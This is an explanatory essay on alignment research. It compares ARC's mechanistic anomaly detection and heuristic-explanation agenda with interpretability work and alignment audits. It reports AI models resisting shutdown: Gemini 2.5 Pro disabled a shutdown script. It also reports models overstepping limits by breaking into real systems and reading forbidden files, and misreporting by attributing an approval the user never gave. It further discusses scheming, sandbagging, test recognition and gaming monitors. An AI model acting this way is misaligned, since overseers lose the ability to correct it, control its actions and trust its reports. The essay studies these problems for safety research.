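Number theory has a simple example of one result with two causes. If n is prime, then xⁿ − x is a multiple of n for every whole number x. Some other numbers also pass this test, the smallest of which is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. They pass for a different reason, and a slightly stronger test quickly distinguishes them from primes. Christiano has said he knows of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can distinguish them. He has asked for counterexamples, because one would be a serious problem for the plan.

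The same method might catch deceptive alignment. In training, a deceptive model gives good answers because it expects people to check them. If it later gives a harmful answer because it sees a chance to seize power, the cause of its behaviour has changed, and the algorithm might detect that change.

Matolcsi (2025) argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that the two cases could equally be described as having the same cause. A schemer always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, so it behaves well in training and betrays people later for the same "usual reason". The algorithm would miss the betrayal if the usual reason were defined broadly, but would also flag a lot of innocent behaviour if it were defined narrowly.

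### False alarms

Innocent behaviour can be unusual too. Suppose no training case contains nanobots, and a robber then uses a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but no training case showed it being protected this way. Matolcsi cannot see how a definition of "unusual" would include tampering with a camera but not this rescue.

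Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen, but expected them only in outlandish situations. He feared that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement had a definite meaning, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC's proposed solution relies on the inconsistent evidence that half-finished tampering leaves. If an AI plans to guard the vault honestly, deleting half of its actions may leave the door unlocked and let the robber take the diamond, in which case every camera will show an empty vault. If the AI plans to fake the pictures, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty stand. Developers could use the predictor to test many partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any of them produced contradictory pictures.

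Matolcsi considers this clever but sees several gaps. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion partial versions, although a good search might not have to try them all. If the AI hires someone to do all the tampering, deleting that step removes all the tampering at once and leaves no contradiction. An honest AI can also fail the test when it defends the cameras against a robber, because removing half of the defence leaves some cameras working and others showing a fake picture. ARC acknowledges this last weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

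He also doubts that the proposal needs ARC's theory. Researchers can already delete parts of a model's input, or add noise to its internal activity, and look for signs of deception. He thinks this research is very promising, but nobody had explained to him why heuristic explanations would be especially useful for it.

### From an idea to a conjecture

ARC often studies an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted but slow model and train a faster one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The task is to detect these cases without running the slow model.

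Matolcsi thinks even this looks hopeless in the worst case. The slow model could be a program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and the fast one a neural network that picks good moves without searching. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's neurons to steps in the search. Without such a match, he doesn't see how the slow model would help anyone detect when the fast one was playing badly on purpose.

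Writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, Winer admits that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He cannot begin to say how it would work, and he does not get the sense that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models get a low loss. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, although he thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked.

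Researchers outside ARC have worked on mechanistic anomaly detection through both theory and experiment. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan on a personal website, proposes mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would be a step towards a solution. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the internal features of language models to flag cases that differed substantially from those seen in training. They found that some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They concluded that such detectors might be good enough when little is at stake. The detectors did not use the kind of explanations ARC wants, so the result shows how hard the task is for current tools but provides little evidence about ARC's approach.

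### Gaming the estimator

One reader asked Christiano why a model that games its training would not learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that a mechanistic loss depends on how the model produces its behaviour, so it can penalise reasoning that would lead to harm elsewhere. He added that ARC would have to analyse its method against a model that was trying to get a low loss, including one doing so in order to take over later.

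His reply explains why gaming a mechanistic loss should be harder, but the loss is only as good as the estimator. In one example from ARC, a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and checks that the results match, which they always do. An estimator that models the network one layer at a time may treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate the chance of a match as one half.

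A model that misbehaved only when 40 such checks all succeeded would misbehave every time, but the same estimator would put the chance at 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. ARC hopes to solve this by detecting that the two calculations are the same. It concluded from this and other examples that modelling one layer at a time is fundamentally flawed. But gradient descent would favour exploiting any similar weakness that remained, because doing so would lower the loss.

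The danger also depends on how hard it is to train a safe model. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a dangerous model, and the estimator passes 1% of the dangerous models and all of the safe ones. A developer who kept starting new runs until one passed would end up with a dangerous model about 8% of the time (0.009/0.109). If only one run in ten produced a dangerous model, the figure would be about 0.1%. Training directly against the estimate could be worse than repeated runs, because every step pushes the weights towards whatever gets a good score from the estimator.

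ARC's main defence is to update the estimator's advice whenever the model learns something, so that the model never has knowledge that the estimator lacks. Matolcsi still worries that the estimates will not be reliable enough to train against. Developers could keep some protection by training against one estimate and holding back an independent test, but if the two shared a flaw, the test would miss the same problems as the estimate.

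### Who decides what to align to?

The most general objection under Christiano's announcement was one reader's argument that alignment depends on people and circumstances outside the network. Following an instruction literally can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on the situation. Judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted requires knowing why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how the result affected others, and whether the employee could have asked.

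This is right about alignment in the broad sense, and ARC's plan does not contradict it. The estimator uses the weights only to predict what the model will do. The detector, which people have to specify separately, determines whether that is acceptable. The reader also accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system looks at data it should not see or takes an irreversible step without asking. Many of the catastrophes ARC worries about, such as a coup, are closer to these than to the subtleties of a manager's wishes, because most people would object to them without needing much context.

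But someone still has to write the specification, which Winer says must be a mathematically defined function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test any ideas about it for years. The version he finds most plausible describes an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The AI must then improve the world by the standards of that judgement without manipulating the user into approving, and telling real improvement from manipulated approval is another version of the diamond problem.

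Christiano divides the work into stages. ARC is now studying computations, where the thing to explain has a precise definition. It would then move on to observations that people can still define easily, and after that to things like "the diamond is present", which ARC would like to define as whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations. He has some ideas about why this should work but says they are far from a complete story. A reader warned that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might actually respond to pictures of diamonds, or to the habits of the people who labelled the data. In the reader's small experiment, a probe could read a property from a model with one wording of a question but did little better than chance with other wordings.

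### Models that keep learning and work together

Other readers asked whether the plan covers AI systems whose weights keep changing after release, and groups of agents that interact for a long time. Christiano did not answer them in that discussion.

Continual learning looks mainly like a problem of cost. ARC already intends to update its advice after every training step, so in principle the updates could continue while the model is in use. But a company would have to pay for them for as long as the model ran, and copies that learned different things would each need their own explanation. The estimate would also have to be ready before the model's next action, whereas during training a developer can wait for it.

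Groups of agents are harder to assess than single agents. Each agent's inputs include what the others write, so the red team can't describe those inputs without predicting how the whole group will behave. Agents that are each safe on ordinary inputs might cause harm together. An estimator could treat the group as one large computation, but a small change in an early message could alter everything after it. Another reader pointed out that the plan assumes someone can tell which short-term actions lead to long-term disaster. ARC's detector would have to do this for the group as well.

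### Faster progress for everyone

One reader argued that if researchers could find compressed explanations of how AI systems do difficult things, they could probably build systems that do the same things much more efficiently. This is a serious concern for ARC, whose best guess is that advice should take the form of a compressed description of the network. One participant in the discussion was already keeping software for analysing networks private, partly because of what it might enable.

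Explanations as large as the network that nobody can read would be less useful for designing better systems. The estimators may be the greater risk. Ordinary training measures the loss by running a network on samples. If mechanistic estimates beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, companies could use them to reduce the compute needed for all training, whether or not they had any safety goal. In ARC's distillation experiment, training this way was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, so the risk is not immediate. But it would grow with ARC's success, because a company in a race would adopt more efficient training before anything else.

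### Full and partial success

Christiano defines full success as ARC being able to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He is convinced that this would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though he does not think it should be obvious to others. Developers with an adequate detector could remove many kinds of planned misbehaviour before a model showed them. They would still need to decide what the model should do instead, and to use anomaly detection or something like it for harms that the detector cannot recognise.

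Hilton sees the two uses as a proof of concept that ARC may revise, and his case does not depend on either. He considers a formal theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks more important, and expects it to be useful for the same reason that a complete human-readable account of a network would be. Matolcsi agrees that the theory would be exciting in itself.

On its own, the theory would help most with networks whose inputs people can describe exactly. Christiano gives the example of the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. He says that explaining why its scores predict the winner when both sides play random moves would be perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. Engineers might use similar methods to estimate how likely rare failures are in a network that controls a machine, if they had a good statistical description of its sensor readings.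 A chatbot's developers would get much less from the theory, because they have no such description of what people will type.

Hilton could find only one alignment use for this limited theory, which involves formally defined catastrophes and inputs. Even there, a model trained on real data might behave as it does because of facts it has learned about the world, and the theory could not yet handle such facts.

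Matolcsi would still be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC could use a single method to explain several networks that perform different algorithmic tasks, and he would begin to hope that the method could work on realistic models. An explanation of only one task would impress him too, but he would want to examine the details before changing his mind about the rest of the plan.

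## Comparison with interpretability research

Interpretability researchers also look inside neural networks, but most of them want findings that a person can read and use. Like ARC, the ambitious ones hope to work out everything a network does. The pragmatic ones look for partial insights that help with a particular safety problem. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards this pragmatic approach since 2025.

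| | ARC's theory | Ambitious interpretability | Pragmatic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an explanation | Advice that lets an estimator match sampling | Readable parts that reproduce a behaviour | A finding that correctly predicts the effect of some change |
| Who must understand it | An algorithm | A person | A person, as far as the task requires |
| How researchers measure progress | Error compared with sampling | Performance left after removing whatever the explanation omits | Results on a safety task, compared with simpler methods |
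| When it could help | After ARC solves several open problems | Probably in some years | Now |

### Readable circuits

Many ambitious researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of neurons and connections that carry out a task. In 2022 a team described a circuit that completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contains more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500 channels in total. The team didn't try to explain the layers between the heads.

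In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) got simpler circuits by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several hand-made tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining neurons often matched natural concepts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* adds that bigger and sparser models could be more capable and still have simpler circuits.

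Leo Gao relies on this work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), his defence of the full goal. He writes that the new circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as the one from 2022, and that a person can often fully understand a circuit in a day. To test a circuit, the team fixed every other part of the model at its average value over the training text and checked that the model could still do the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons picked at random from the whole model are also much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

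ARC needs more than this test can provide. Suppose one part of a model does nothing until it detects that the year is 2032. On text from earlier years its activity is always zero, so fixing it at its average changes nothing, and a circuit that left the part out would pass. Gao would like to use a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. This test would also miss the part if none of the inputs mentioned 2032. A mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour in 2032 would have to take the part into account.

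Each of these circuits also explains only one task. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked what would follow if researchers could explain a model on many small regions of its data but had no single explanation covering all of them. The safety risk would be an input that falls between the regions. ARC wants one body of advice for the whole network, which would avoid this problem but is much harder to produce.

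### Reading the largest models neuron by neuron

Circuits are easier to find if each neuron represents a single concept. Many researchers came to doubt that neurons work this way because of examples such as a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study the network.

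In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence. He went back to InceptionV1, an image model. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but he reports that 99–100% of the neurons there become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. He also says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

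This is the boldest claim for ambitious interpretability on very large models. If it holds up, researchers could study a network directly, without first training a second one to interpret it. But it would not be enough for ARC, because knowing what a neuron responds to does not fully determine what the network will do. For example, ARC's descriptions of neurons in its 432-parameter network were not enough to derive the network's accuracy. The claim also covers only most neurons, and a hidden behaviour might depend on the rest.

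### Can a person understand a whole model?

One reader of Gao's post doubted that humans can fully understand AI models, because the models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. The reader wrote that a person might look up only the details that bear on one question, but to be sure of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which requires knowing the whole model.

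That leaves approximate arguments, which the reader was once more optimistic about. One practical obstacle is self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable a component. Suppose component A finds the right answer in 90% of cases, and component B acts only when A fails and is right in 90% of the cases it handles. Together they are right in 99% of cases. Disabling either one lowers accuracy to 90%, so each seems to contribute only 9 percentage points, and the two together seem to account for only 18 of the 99.

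ARC avoids the first of these difficulties because nobody would have to read its explanations. Self-repair might also be less of a problem for ARC. If the advice recorded that B acts only when A fails, an estimator could calculate 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 without disabling anything. But something still has to find that link, along with all the others like it in a large network.

AI may also make the limits of human understanding less important. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. If agents could assemble millions of readable findings and answer questions about them, no single person would need to understand the whole model. People would have to trust the agents, but they could check any individual finding themselves, which they could not do with ARC's explanations.

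### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why the team gave up that goal. Much of their evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which the team studied for much of 2024.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. For example, it might describe the few thousand numbers in a layer's activity using 50 active features out of 100,000. Ideally, each feature would match a concept people recognise, so researchers could interpret any activity inside the model.

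The team measured progress by how accurately the features could rebuild the original activity. New designs reduced the error but did not come close to removing it, and the researchers couldn't say how low it had to be. Even if the features account for 99% of the variance in a layer's activity, the remaining error is typically a tenth as large as the activity itself, because √0.01 = 0.1.

Researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also gave poor results when researchers used them to remove knowledge from a model.

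Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing results in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort researchers had put into them.

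Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as internal signals that a model recognises a person or place. Nanda and colleagues therefore concluded that autoencoders had some use but did not justify the field's level of investment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote more bluntly that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". Nanda's team describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and accepts that it might work with more time.

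These results are direct evidence against one way of breaking a network into readable concepts. They are much weaker evidence against ARC's approach, because its estimators do not need such concepts. The post's broader conclusion matters more for ARC. Nanda and colleagues think that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They say that researchers have made little progress on the tail, and they themselves are content to ignore it or limit its effects.

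ARC cannot ignore the rules in the tail. Christiano wrote in the comments under *Returning to ARC* that the group wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding and never expects to discard detail as models grow. If these rules are mostly unrelated, an estimator might get good results by assuming that their effects are independent. But if training has adjusted them to work together, the advice has to record how they do so. We don't know which case is closer to the truth for large language models.

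### Help within 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's main aim had been to fully understand how networks work, but over the past year it has turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at levels above individual mechanisms.

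One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also has incidents to investigate, including some in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, they often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

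The team's newer tools already work on frontier models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

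Such confirmation matters because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and a description might allow that while misleading a human reader. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activity that produced it, and that the describing model can make up thoughts. ARC would not accept these descriptions as explanations either, since they do not show how the weights turn a thought into an action.

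Another of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. The original version averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by sorting the activity into groups, measuring each group separately and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. Their version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

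According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the paper that introduced the lens found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with. Beneath them is a much larger volume of automatic processing. This seems to me the most useful frontier result of 2026 for judging the pragmatic approach. A plan to deceive people would probably need deliberate reasoning, and investigators could look for it in the small set. But a simple learned habit of misbehaving in certain circumstances might need no deliberate reasoning and never appear there.

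ARC has no comparable result on any language model that people use. If superintelligence is a year or two away, Anthropic's tools are far more likely than ARC's to be ready in time.

These tools may not remain reliable, however. One reader of Gao's post argued that acting on what they find puts pressure on models to hide it. Using a tool's results to choose between training methods applies less pressure than training directly against the tool, but it still applies some. Another reader warned that a model might in the worst case encrypt its thoughts. Gao similarly argues for deeper understanding because people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

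### How to judge unfinished research

Nanda and colleagues now judge research by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal with future ones. They also recommend trying the simplest method first. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt clearly gave priority to the shutdown, the model always complied, so the researchers didn't need to examine its internal activity.

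Gao prefers to measure understanding itself. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. In an earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic similarly complains that the field's explanations account for little of models' performance.

ARC's sampling benchmark sets how small an error has to be, a question that troubled the DeepMind team. Christiano says this relatively precise standard makes it obvious that ARC has not finished. The standard is still far from a safety goal, because nobody has shown that an estimator that beats sampling on small networks would help detect a deceptive model. Nanda and colleagues ask for an especially convincing link to safety when researchers use toy models.

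In 2024 an interpretability researcher, in a discussion under an overview of ARC's agenda, challenged ARC about this distance between its mathematics and real models. The overview had a diagram in which heuristic explanations supported all the later steps towards alignment. The researcher liked the idea of heuristic explanations but saw only vague arguments for making everything else depend on them. The researcher said the physicist Stephen Wolfram could draw a similar diagram in which all of physics follows from cellular automata, simple programs like the Game of Life.

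The researcher wanted ARC to start from specific examples and generalise from them. ARC had no guess, for instance, about which quantities an estimator should treat as independent in an image model that draws a cat's fur. The researcher argued that some of the deepest mathematics in physics came from trying to explain why quite different physical systems behave alike, and that physicists would have achieved much less by analysing magnets in complete generality.

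Theorists often avoid making assumptions about real networks because training might make those assumptions false. The researcher thought this was a problem mainly for exact assumptions, such as a certain number being zero. Other assumptions remain true under any small change to the network, so training could make them false only through large changes that people would notice. If real networks satisfy assumptions of this second kind, ARC may be making its problem harder than necessary by preparing for every possible network.

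Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC started on heuristic explanations. He still wanted a mathematical account of networks rather than stories about them, but he agreed that ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas. He added that ARC experimented on toy systems to learn from putting its ideas into practice, not to test assumptions about real models. The sampling benchmark and AlgZoo have since tested ARC's ideas more clearly, but only on tiny or random networks. The researcher's objection still applies to anything like a language model.

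They also disagreed about baselines, the simpler methods that a new method has to beat. Hilton had written that interpretability had done very little to beat them on practical tasks. The researcher replied that by this standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops, and that it would be better to ask whether the field had made principled predictions that could turn out to be false. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field on practical grounds, with examples such as the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model.

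Beating a baseline seems a fair requirement for a tool that someone wants to use now, but not for an unfinished theory. Hilton's standard would also count against ARC, whose method did worse than importance sampling in his experiments with Wu. An unfinished theory still needs to show progress in some other way, and the AlgZoo networks provide a test that ARC could fail. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but they think too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

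### Two other theories of neural networks

Gao names two other theories that might explain networks without relying on circuits. Singular learning theory could explain why models generalise as they do, and computational mechanics could explain how they represent beliefs.

Singular learning theory studies which solutions learning favours. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both between −1 and 1, and its loss is (ab)². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. If the loss were a² + b², there would be only one perfect setting. About 5.6% of all settings give a loss below 0.0001 in the first case, compared with 0.008% in the second. The learning coefficient measures how quickly this share shrinks as the required loss gets smaller. In an idealised form of learning, if two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient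 is favoured.

Researchers have tracked this coefficient while training small language models and found that changes in it coincide with new abilities, such as continuing a repeated pattern. Tracking it might help ARC notice when structure forms during training. But researchers estimate the coefficient by varying the weights and measuring the loss on data, so it is not a mechanistic estimate. It also measures how complex a solution is, so ARC could not use it to predict what the model will do in 2032.

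Researchers in computational mechanics start from the data and ask what a perfect predictor must track. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. After three heads, the chance that it is the biased coin is about 85%, and the chance of another head is about 84%. However long the sequence gets, a perfect predictor needs only the current probability that the coin is biased.

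If there are three possible hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur may form an intricate pattern. Researchers have trained small transformers on sequences like this and found the predicted pattern in their internal activity, which is the kind of falsifiable success Hilton's critic asked for. This result is hard to repeat with ordinary text because nobody knows the hidden process that produces the text. The theory also describes what an ideal predictor would believe, while ARC has to estimate what an imperfect model will do.

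### Which is more likely to succeed?

Christiano thinks people should evaluate ambitious interpretability the same way as ARC's agenda, especially when researchers want explanations good enough to train against. He considers ARC significantly more likely to succeed, but calls this his "own biased view" and says both projects are extremely hard.

ARC's approach does not require networks to be simple enough for people to read, and if its search for explanations worked, it could handle larger models by using more compute. Gao accepts that his sparse-model approach cannot scale to frontier models by itself, but he hopes that researchers who study an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 would learn how to build one at the level of GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the largest models.

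There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Ambitious interpretability can already explain parts of trained language models, while ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 parameters. Incomplete interpretability can also be useful. Someone who understood a third of a model's circuits might find a hidden aim among them, but an estimator with advice about only a third of the model could not give a trustworthy probability of catastrophe. By Wiblin's account, interpretability as a whole has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, which means many more people are trying to solve its problems.

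ARC is more likely than interpretability research to produce a loss that penalises behaviour nobody has seen, because its method is designed for that, unlike the search for readable circuits. If the aim is to learn something useful about a real model in the next few years, interpretability is well ahead.

Sparse models could test both approaches. Cumulant propagation would probably do badly on them, because the sum a neuron receives from only a few inputs is not nearly normal. But if a neuron has four inputs that are each on or off, an estimator can check all 16 combinations, and a readable circuit shows which inputs matter. ARC could try to derive a model's accuracy on a task from its weights, using one of Gao's circuits for that task as advice. If that worked, ARC could get its first explanations of a language model's behaviour from readable circuits. If it failed even on a sparse model,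 the circuits would be leaving out something that affects what the model does, and ARC would have little reason to expect better results on ordinary networks.

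## Comparison with alignment audits

In an alignment audit, researchers can search for hidden aims or bad behaviour with any mix of tests and interpretability tools, without a full account of how the model works. They can therefore audit the largest models today, and a company can act on the results before a release. Concluding that a model has no hidden aim is much harder, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

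### Four teams and a hidden aim

The best-known trial of such audits is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human judgement during training. They first trained the model on documents about errors that these graders supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the aim.

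Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

Access clearly mattered, but we can't tell from the game which kind mattered most, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The data contained documents about the errors the model exploited, so a team that searched for the right words could read about the aim almost directly. If a model developed an aim by accident, its data would probably contain no such documents.

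### Automated auditors

Human teams are slow, and they can't play the same auditing game twice. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore built three AI agents to do parts of the work. The first investigated the model from the Marks game. According to Maxim's *When AI Snitches*, it identified the cause of the model's behaviour in 10–13% of attempts, and in 42% when a further agent combined findings from several investigations. The second wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had specified, and these gave the expected result in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated in the three subtlest behaviours. The third searched broadly for worrying conversations, which a human then had to review.

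One hidden aim is too few to compare auditing methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

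The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one further tool at a time. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
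| Many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many varied requests to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to write many diverse prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often did not use them. It never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

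A stronger auditor would probably do better than this one. But the scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, nine of the ten guesses might be false leads, and there might be nothing to find.

### Whether internal tools beat questioning

In AuditBench, tools that examined the model's internals sometimes beat chat alone but not the best sets of prompts. On the models that were easiest to audit, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the auditing agent did slightly worse on average with internal tools.

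One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked up features related to regulation. With two of the prompting tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16. On another model, which secretly wrote code that only appeared to pass its tests, the autoencoder again found relevant features, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it.

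Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour that they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

In a separate 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The advantage of prompts in AuditBench may therefore depend on the type of behaviour. Flattery appears in ordinary conversation, but to detect sandbagging an auditor has to compare a model's performance with an ability the model never shows.

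### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose one in ten models has a dangerous hidden aim and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such aims 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.5%. The average success rate on the hardest group of AuditBench models was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

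Nobody knows which rate applies to a frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than natural cases, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a network. An aim that formed gradually over a whole training run might be spread more widely. But the researchers also trained their models not to confess, and a model that picked up a bad behaviour by accident might not hide it.

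### What the companies did in autumn 2026

Anthropic's main pre-release test is an automated behavioural audit. One AI model, the investigator, invents users, tool results and other details to see how the target model behaves, and a second model scores the conversation. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes the version used earlier in 2026, which had 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 written scenarios and scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

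The audit of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released on 1 September, was one part of a larger assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models says that staff also examined the model's internals, training data and use inside the company. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and automated tests generated tens of thousands.

The model scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more likely to lie when an operator told it to and the harm seemed low. Monitoring of internal use found that the model got around restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. In one case, it attributed to the user an approval that the user had never written.

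A testing partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its permitted environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner then checked older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic considered the incident minor, but says its internal evaluations had not caught it. A behaviour that occurs once in 5,000 runs has about a two in three chance of never appearing in 2,000 tests.

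More serious incidents also surfaced late. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures.

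Anthropic says its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of groups of agents. It also says some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations. ARC makes a very similar argument for estimating rare events from a model's weights. Anthropic acknowledges the limitation even though it has good reason to want audits to be sufficient.

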